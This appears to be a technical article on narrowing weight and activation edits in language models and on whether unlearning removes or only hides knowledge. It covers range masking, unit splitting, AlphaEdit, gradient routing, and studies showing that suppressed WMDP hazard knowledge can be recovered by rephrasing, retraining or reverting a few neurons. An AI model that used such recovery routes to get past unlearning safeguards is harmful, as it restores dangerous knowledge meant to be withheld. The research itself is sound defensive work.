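Copying the heads almost restored the original model's behaviour. With only 36 questions, the difference between 27 and 23 safe answers could easily be chance, but the difference between 1 and 9 unsafe answers is harder to attribute to chance. The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, where 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. The search had found only 5 units before the researcher relaxed the limit on the science score. Both results come from one training recipe and one random seed.

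The choice of heads mattered more here than in the truthfulness experiment, where random heads did nearly as well. On the multiple-choice questions, copying the 17 heads moved the gap between the safe and unsafe answers' scores by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But it also moved the corresponding gap on science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Science accuracy stayed at 100 percent, so counting only correct answers would not have revealed this side effect. The random units weren't included in the written test. Choosing them from the same layers as the 17 heads would have made the control stricter.

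Copying activations from 17 heads is also a bigger change than the number suggests, because those activations contain the results of everything the original model has computed up to those layers, including in its MLP layers. The experiment shows that these heads can pass on enough of that information to restore safe answers. It doesn't show that changing these heads' weights would work, and it didn't test whether the repaired model kept anything useful it had learned from fine-tuning.

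A head edit can pass a check on general ability and still do serious damage, as happened in a related search in the same project. The search looked for units to zero in a chat model to make it less sycophantic. The three highest-scoring units were heads in the first layer, and all three passed the science check used to test general ability. But zeroing them one at a time lowered the model's agreeableness score from 99 percent to 51, 57 and 82 percent. The search rejected these heads and then found nine others, along with three blocks of neurons. Zeroing those lowered sycophancy from 97 to 78 percent and left agreeableness at 99 percent.

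## Can the target be made smaller than a whole component?

Changing the "John" neuron affects text about both the password cracker and the Gospel, because the edit applies whenever the neuron is active. In an attention head, an editor can narrow the edit by removing one direction at a time. A neuron writes along only one direction, so an editor can instead change the neuron only at certain activations, split it according to its inputs, or look for a weight change that has no effect on a list of protected texts. Someone who controls training can also give a topic its own neurons from the start.

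### Editing within a range of activation

Suppose concept A drives a neuron to an activation between 1 and 2, and concept B drives it to between 4 and 6. To remove A, an editor can set the activation to zero when it falls between 1 and 2 and leave it unchanged otherwise. This preserves the neuron's full contribution on text about B. Treating positive and negative activations separately wouldn't help here, since both concepts produce positive ones.

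This has to be steering, because a change to the neuron's output vector applies at every activation.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, turned the idea into a method called NeuronLens. They run text labelled with a concept through the model, calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each activation, and take the concept's range to be

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

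If the activations follow a bell curve, this covers nearly 99 percent of them. In the example, A could have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and B a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

If B's mean is lowered to 2.5, its range becomes 1.5 to 3.5, and the edit zeroes the roughly 11 percent of its activations that fall between 1 and 2. If B's mean is 1.5, the same as A's, the edit zeroes 79 percent of them. With B's mean at 2.5, narrowing the edit's range to within one standard deviation of A's mean (1.3 to 1.7) reduces the share of B's activations zeroed to about 2 percent, but the edit then misses about a third of the text about A.

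Haider and colleagues tested this on classification, such as deciding whether a news story is about sport or business. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model, not MLP neurons. They zeroed 30 percent of the coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B and 50 percent in a fine-tuned GPT-2, either completely or only when a coordinate's value fell within the target concept's range. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

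| Model | Texts | Target, whole coordinate | Target, range only | Other concepts, whole coordinate | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | News topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | News topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
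| Llama 3.2 3B | Encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the edit to a range removed the target about as well as editing the whole component, and always did less damage to the other concepts. The largest improvement, 25 points, was in Llama on encyclopedia topics. But Llama still lost 66 points on the other topics, so the edit was not precise. GPT-2 lost only 1.5 points on the same texts.

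Overlap probably explains much of this. In Llama, 42 percent of comparisons between two emotions showed more than 75 percent overlap, and the range helped least there. For encyclopedia topics, the share of comparisons with that much overlap was 24 percent in Llama and 9 percent in GPT-2.

Range masking also reduced general ability less. When the target was an encyclopedia topic, zeroing whole coordinates raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.2, while zeroing only the values within the range raised it to 7.9. In Gemma 2 2B, range masking also did less damage than switching off whole SAE features, which suggests that those features mix concepts as well.

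Haider and colleagues got better results by suppressing activations completely in the middle of a concept's range and halving them at the edges, where other concepts are more likely to appear. When they targeted one encyclopedia topic this way, accuracy on the other topics fell by 21.5 points, compared with 55.1 points when they replaced every activation in the range with the same value.

The main drawback is that each concept to be edited needs labelled text. Haider and colleagues used 400 examples for each narrow concept, such as pronouns or brackets. They didn't test single facts, and two facts about Olympic host cities might well activate a neuron equally strongly.

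### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Two concepts that produce the same activation may still do so through different inputs. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use this to split a unit into subunits, mostly in image models. In their main tests, a unit is one coordinate of an MLP layer's output. Leaving out a constant, its value is a sum over the layer's neurons:

$$a_u = \sum_j W_{u,j}\, q_j$$

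Here $q_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $W_{u,j}$ is the weight that connects it to the unit. The split works like this:

1. Find the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. For an image model, these are patches of images.
2. For each one, list the contributions $W_{u,j}\,q_j$ and scale the list to length 1, so that only the pattern matters.
3. Group similar lists into clusters. Each cluster should correspond to one concept, and the clustering algorithm decides how many there are.
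4. Create one subunit per cluster. If neuron $j$ contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, give its whole weight to that subunit. If several clusters share the lead, divide the weight among them, and if none stands out, divide it equally among all the subunits.

For example, a unit might have weights (2, 3, 1) on three neurons, where the first responds to dogs, the second to violins and the third to both. The unit can be split into a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). A picture of a violin that produces activations (0, 1, 1) gives the original unit a value of 4, of which 0.5 comes from the dog subunit. Ablating the dog subunit removes an eighth of the unit's response to the violin, while ablating the whole unit removes all of it.

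The subunits' weights always add up to the original unit's weights, so splitting a unit doesn't change what the model does. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions are never exact. The split also needs no labels. Because each subunit is a plain weighted sum, subtracting its weights from the original row would permanently ablate it.

Bağcı and colleagues tested editing by trying to remove one object from a model's description of a photograph while keeping the rest. They used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, and 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it. For each pair, they asked a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and used attribution patching to find the subunits that pushed the answer most towards "Yes". They then suppressed those subunits while the model wrote a caption. A language model judged whether the caption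 still mentioned the object, and a word search counted how many of the other objects remained in the caption.

They tried 45 combinations of strength and number of subunits for each method. The table shows the combination with the highest product of the two scores, in percent. The four autoencoders differ in how they are trained and how they pick active features.

| What they suppressed | Target removed | Other objects kept | Product |
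|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55.4 | 41.3 | 22.9 |
| Archetypal SAE features | 45.0 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Matryoshka SAE features | 47.7 | 59.9 | 28.6 |
| BatchTopK SAE features | 47.5 | 64.0 | 30.4 |
| Matching pursuit SAE features | 52.9 | 60.4 | 31.9 |
| DUNE subunits | 69.1 | 56.3 | 38.9 |

A comparison at similar rates of removal is fairer. With a slightly smaller set of subunits, DUNE removed 54.1 percent of the targets and kept 67.0 percent of the other objects in the captions, so it still lost about a third of them. It kept about 7 percentage points more of the other objects than the best autoencoder did and 26 points more than the original units did.

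Part of DUNE's lead over the autoencoders comes from reconstruction error. Even with no features suppressed, running the model on the archetypal autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the share of other objects kept to 79.8 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for DUNE. Adding the error back, as other researchers do when they edit through features, would have reduced this loss.

The test is also easier than a permanent edit, because Bağcı and colleagues chose a new set of subunits for every image. To stop the model from ever mentioning cakes, an editor would need one set that worked for every image. A caption can also pass the test by misidentifying the object. After one edit to remove a train, the model described the train as a tractor on a gravel path.

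Units in two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, have also been split, again without changing the models' outputs. Whether the subunits were easier to interpret than SAE features depended on the measure and on how active a subunit had to be to count. Neither model was edited. Splitting one layer of a fairly small image model took 26 to 30 hours on one GPU, though this only has to be done once.

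### Keeping a weight edit away from protected text

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) list what must not change and look for a weight edit that has no effect on it, instead of narrowing the component.

A weight edit made for one text also affects another text to the extent that their keys overlap. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to protect, and let $\Delta$ be the change to the layer's output weights $W$. If $\Delta K_0 = 0$, the edit leaves the layer's output unchanged for every protected key.

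To find such a change, take the eigenvectors $u$ of $K_0K_0^\top$ whose eigenvalue is zero. For each of them,

$$0 = u^\top K_0 K_0^\top u = \lVert K_0^\top u \rVert^2$$

so $u$ is at right angles to every protected key. These free directions make up the null space. Put them side by side in a matrix $\hat U$ and define $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps only the part that lies along free directions, which for a protected key is nothing. Any edit of the form $\Delta P$ is therefore safe:

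$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta\,(PK_0) = WK_0$$

For a single edit that should add the vector $v$ at the key $k$, the smallest safe change and the fraction of it that reaches another key $k'$ are

$$\Delta P = \frac{v\,(Pk)^\top}{k^\top P k}, \qquad p(k, k') = \frac{k^\top P k'}{k^\top P k}$$

The fraction is zero for every protected key, however similar it is to $k$, as long as $k$ has a free part. ROME only gives less weight to common activation patterns, while AlphaEdit excludes them.

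Text outside the sample has no such guarantee, and the projection can even increase the edit's effect on it. For example, in a layer with three neurons where the protected keys use only the first two, an edit at the key (2, 1, 1) can depend only on the third neuron. An ordinary rank-one edit would have a sixth of its full effect on a text with the key (0, 0, 1), but the projected edit has its full effect on that text.

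The protection isn't exact for the sample either. Fang and colleagues use keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and one of these layers in Llama 3 8B has only 14,336 neurons. With that many keys, almost every direction is used at least slightly, so they treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero.

Their results fit this picture. The table shows scores on CounterFact after 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

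| Model | Method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit is clearly better than MEMIT, but Llama still lost nearly 22 points on neighbouring subjects when edited with it. The proof that preserved knowledge stays the same covers only the keys in the sample, and the 100,000 facts sampled are a small part of what the model knows.

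Free directions are also limited. AlphaEdit penalises large changes, and working through its formula for a single edit shows that the layer adds only part of the intended vector:

$$\frac{s}{1+s}\,v, \qquad s = k^\top P k$$

Here $s$ is the squared length of the key's free part. The edit has 90 percent of its intended strength when $s = 9$ and 9 percent when $s = 0.1$. AlphaEdit also penalises disturbing earlier edits. If it protected them perfectly, each would use up one free direction. With $r$ free directions at the start, a fraction $1 - n/r$ of the original $s$ would remain on average after $n$ edits with random keys. New edits would then have to be weaker or disturb the old ones.

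For the same reason, the projection doesn't combine well with editing only a few neurons. An edit to five output vectors has five directions available, and protecting five texts with different activation patterns can rule out all of them. AlphaEdit can protect so much because it changes nearly every neuron in the layer by a small amount.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the original CounterFact scores for edit success and locality, then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of edits after which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

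| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A model that had lost all preference between the two answers would score about 50, so at 5,000 edits all four models had failed. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may have run out. That would explain the two models that stayed broken, but not GPT-J's almost complete recovery, since more edits don't free up directions. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an evaluation error. If it is, the collapse at 5,000 edits could also be an evaluation error.

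Other abilities declined more gradually. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and after about 5,000 edits the model also became worse at telling which requests to refuse. The edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probabilities looked fine, though a fault in the released code may partly explain this.

How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. It worked on Qwen2.5 3B but reached only 45 percent edit success on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma normalises the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the vector added is no longer the one AlphaEdit calculated.

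### Giving a topic its own neurons during training

The methods so far have to work with whatever mixture of concepts training has left in a component. Gradient routing tries to prevent the mixture. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, decide in advance which neurons should learn a topic, and block other parts of the model from learning it. In a layer with activations $a$ and a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, they replace $a$ with

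$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The stop function leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. The model therefore computes the same output, but the training signal passes only through neurons where the mask is 1. The mask depends on the text. For example, for a passage about viruses, it lets the signal through only at the designated neurons. After training, researchers delete those neurons and train the model briefly on other text to repair the damage.

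Cloud and colleagues tested this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the designated neurons at first greatly raised the loss on both virology and general text. They then repaired the model with general text and retrained it on a couple of virology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. After that, the loss was still 0.182 higher on virology text and 0.032 higher on general text, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 20 percent and 3 percent. The lasting effect was therefore mostly on virology, but a 20 percent increase is far from complete ignorance of the subject.

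The method doesn't need a label on every dangerous passage, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Sacramento", which they had never routed. But those tokens also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida", so deleting the coordinate to remove California would probably affect other states.

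Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It sets aside some MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as belonging to the target topic, the whole model runs, but only the designated weights change.
- On text labelled as general, the designated weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
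- On unlabelled text, everything runs and trains normally.

After training, the designated weights are permanently set to zero. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text about the target mostly changed these weights, although it could have taught the rest of the model too. One likely reason is that the gradient for a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so neurons that already respond to the topic learn the most from new text about it. Leakage into the other weights fell as the model's size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

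In their most realistic test, they used selective gradient masking to try to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with filtering biology articles out of the training data, and with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same loss on general text, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Filters miss some biology, which the model then learns as usual.

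The method needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability. In an earlier test, which removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, it also left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. Both models are tiny by current standards.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that already contain the hazardous knowledge. Training on hazardous text updates only the router and a set of removable experts, and the router can't send general text to those experts during training. The original experts train only on general text, so the hazardous knowledge they hold should gradually fade. Attention, the embeddings and the shared experts stay frozen throughout, so removing the experts would leave any hazardous knowledge in those weights intact.

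### Labels, samples or control of training

Which method an editor can use depends mostly on what they have.

| Method | Kind of change | What it needs | Where it can still cause damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLens | Steering | Labelled examples of the target concept | Concepts that activate the component equally strongly |
| DUNE | Steering, or a weight edit if one subtracts a subunit | Unlabelled data, and a way to pick the subunits | Concepts that arrive through the same inputs |
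| AlphaEdit | Weight edit | A sample of what to preserve | Text outside the sample |
| Gradient routing and selective gradient masking | Training, then ablation | Control of training, and labels for part of the data | Topics close to the target |

Nobody has tried all four methods on the same edit, and the published tests differ in their components, models and tasks. Gradient routing is suited to removing a whole topic chosen before training, and can't replace "Tokyo" with "Los Angeles" in a finished model.

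For the "John" neuron, targeting a range of activations would help only if the Gospel and the password cracker activate it to different degrees. Splitting the neuron looks more promising, because words about scripture and words about passwords probably reach it through different inputs. The neuron is gated and has two input vectors, so one could keep the gate's vector unchanged and split the other into two vectors that sum to it. AlphaEdit could protect the answer about the password cracker if its sample included a similar prompt, but it would have to edit the rest of the layer too, because a single neuron has only one direction and the protected prompt already uses it.

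## Does a narrow edit remove knowledge or hide it?

Narrowing an edit reduces its off-target effects but may also make it miss part of its target. The model then stops giving the old answer on the test, but the knowledge behind that answer stays in its weights.

An edit can produce good test scores and still only hide knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, partly to compare methods for removing such knowledge. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), steering lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, where guessing would give about 25 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell by less than one point. By these scores the edit was successful and precise,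 but it changed no weights, so all the hazardous knowledge is still in the model.

A sensible test of whether an edit removed a fact is to compare the edited model with one that never learned it. If the edited model can produce or relearn the fact more easily, the edit has suppressed at least part of the knowledge instead of removing it. A narrow edit can fail this test because the model can still retrieve the fact through other components, because later layers compensate for the missing component, or because further training restores what the edit took out.

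### Several routes to one fact

Shone and Dunlap found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct recalls facts through several paths at once. For 15 of 18 test facts, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the answer, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). FiNE, by comparison, edits about 20 neurons per fact.

One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. After the intervention, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The remaining neurons were apparently still enough to produce the right kind of author from the right region. That may be acceptable for a question about literature, but if the fact were somebody's home address, a model that no longer gave the street but still named the town would be leaking private information.

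A narrow edit tends to hide such a fact rather than remove it. Suppose the right answer has only one rival and outscores it by 5, with 100 neurons each contributing 0.05 of that lead. Its probability is then 99.3 percent. Ablating 20 of the neurons cuts the lead to 4, which lowers the probability only to 98.2 percent. To change the answer through so few neurons, an editor has to write something new into them. If the new vectors push the score by 6 towards the rival, the right answer's probability falls to 27 percent, but all 100 original contributions remain. Anything that weakens the push can bring the old answer back, as some prompts did with ROME's edits.

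### Later layers that compensate

Ablating a component often changes the output less than the component's direct contribution would suggest, because later parts of the model compensate for its absence. Researchers call this **self-repair**. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to compensate. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

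Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next token. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the score with the change in the direct effect:

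$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Several models showed some self-repair for many heads in their later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and its prediction improved when it lost a head that had been helping.

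Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else in the model responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

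With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the score changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Normalisation has removed more than half of the expected loss of 0.5, even though no other component compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

This kind of repair helps the right token less than the formula suggests, because the scores of rival tokens grow too. Suppose a rival had a score of 13 and the head had no direct effect on it. The right token's lead then falls from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.50 without the change of scale. An editor should therefore measure the token's lead over a rival as well as its score.

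Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write. When there is less to cancel, they subtract less. Rushing and Nanda found that only a few neurons do this at a time and that they differ between prompts, so an editor can't ablate one fixed set of them along with the head.

Self-repair happens within a single run, without any change to the weights. It can make an edit fail even if the model has no second copy of the fact, because neither a smaller scale nor a weaker cancellation contains any information about García Márquez.

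### Relearning a pruned concept

Many people fine-tune open models after downloading them, so an edit also has to persist through further training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on three small models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first trained each model to find and classify names in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero, which is a much broader edit than changing a few neurons. They then retrained the models on the original task.

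The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
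| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Pruning removed nearly all of DistilBERT's ability, and retraining restored almost all of it within two epochs. In the retrained model, more of the neurons most associated with places were in the middle layers. Layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 percent, while the last layer's fell from 22 to 9 percent. Some of this shift was inevitable, because the pruning had removed more of these neurons from the last layer than from any other.

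The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before pruning. Lo and colleagues compared the average meaning of the five words that most activated each neuron before pruning and after retraining. One DistilBERT neuron initially responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs it responded to "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". The neuron had gained a new meaning and kept the old one, so ablating it to remove place names a second time would disturb both.

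The evidence for this pattern is weaker in DistilGPT2, where most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had taken over the concept. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between a neuron's old meaning and its new one.

DistilGPT2 is also a poor example of removal. Pruning its place neurons did much less damage than pruning random ones, so the ranking can't have identified the neurons the task depended on most. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so Lo and colleagues taught the models the concept again, and even a model with no trace of it would have learned something. The original training took three epochs, so recovery within two isn't clear evidence that the old knowledge had survived. The experiment does show that a pruned model has enough spare capacity to regain the concept.

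### Unlearned models that still rank the right answer first

A better test for surviving knowledge is to retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts and ask about others that can't be inferred from them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024, and 新智元 reports that accuracy on the other facts returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. The retraining data didn't contain those facts, so they must still have been in the weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes the same kind of recovery and attributes it to "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the knowledge without removing it. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even fine-tuning on text that seems unrelated can bring forgotten content back.

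In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Their first evidence comes from scoring the same 1,987 questions in another way. In WMDP's usual format, a model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models did little better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

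A model with no knowledge of the subject could get some of these questions right from the wording of the answers alone. Scoring a model that had never seen such material would show how often this happens. The other nine models may still have the knowledge, since a model whose internal processing is badly disturbed would also rank the answers poorly.

Changes inside the models are a different kind of evidence, and they fall into two patterns. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger, an input that sets off an otherwise hidden behaviour. The text disrupts the model's internal computation, so the model can't use its knowledge. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test seem to work this way. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 note, had already described this mechanism in RMU, a widely used unlearning method.

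In models trained with four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then become less likely than another answer near the end. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text before unlearning became 3 to 50 times as active, and with TAR the increase could reach several hundred times. Searching for the hazardous knowledge in the neurons that changed most would therefore turn up general-purpose neurons and miss the ones that hold it.

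Shone and Dunlap also reversed small parts of what unlearning had changed. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In a related experiment on two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. This is stronger evidence than the new scoring that the knowledge was hidden, because such a small reversal could hardly have restored that many facts to a model that had lost them.

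### Wider edits

An editor could try to remove every way the model can retrieve a fact by changing more components, but those components also affect how the model processes other text. Even if each neuron that supports the fact is strongly active on only 2 percent of other tokens, independently of the other neurons, ablating 273 of them would affect more than 99 percent of those tokens. The editor would therefore have to check a much larger range of text for side effects.

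Results from unlearning are consistent with this trade-off. SimNPO resisted part of the attack by Boglioni and colleagues but lowered their larger model's general knowledge score by at least 25 points. Choosing a better place to edit can ease the trade-off, as Guo and colleagues found when they edited the layers that look up facts. But a behaviour may have many possible sources. Eswar and colleagues could produce refusal with largely different sets of rows, so removing one set may leave another that can still produce it.

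The trade-off is less severe for someone who controls training. Shilov and colleagues confined a topic to designated weights and then deleted those weights. They fine-tuned their models on the missing biology and counted the steps each one took to catch up with a model trained on everything. A model unlearned with RMU took no more than 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The model with the deleted weights took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, the same as a model trained without biology and related subjects. Deleting the weights therefore comes close to removal, judged against a model that never learned the topic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also isolate dangerous knowledge during pretraining, using modules that a developer can switch on or off. Switching a module off only suppresses its knowledge, so a developer who releases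 the weights would have to leave the module out.

### Telling removal from suppression

Testers can reveal suppressed knowledge with little work by rephrasing a question, offering a list of answers or comparing the probabilities of whole answers. Probes on the early layers can find information that never reaches the output, provided that the same probes fail on a model that never learned it. Retraining is usually the most demanding test. Testers should retrain the model on one part of the forgotten material and measure recovery on another, then do the same with a model that never learned the material. Without that comparison, they can't distinguish recovering a fact from learning it from scratch.

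Any of these tests can show that knowledge remains, but a model that passes them all may still have knowledge they missed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that nobody can currently certify that an unlearning method has truly removed knowledge from a deployed model.

Whether this matters depends on who might try to get the knowledge back. The survey sets out how robust a defence needs to be against each kind of threat. Suppression may be enough if people can only send ordinary prompts to a model on a company's servers. It isn't enough if they can download the weights, and letting customers fine-tune the model also exposes it to retraining. Suppression would also be a weak answer to a legal demand to delete someone's data.

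Determined users may not need that much access. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft study in which changing the questions and prompting strategically revealed information that standard tests had suggested was gone. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

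Suppressing an outdated fact can be better than removing it when nobody is trying to undo the edit. A model edited to output Los Angeles as the next Olympic host should still be able to output Tokyo as the host in 2021.
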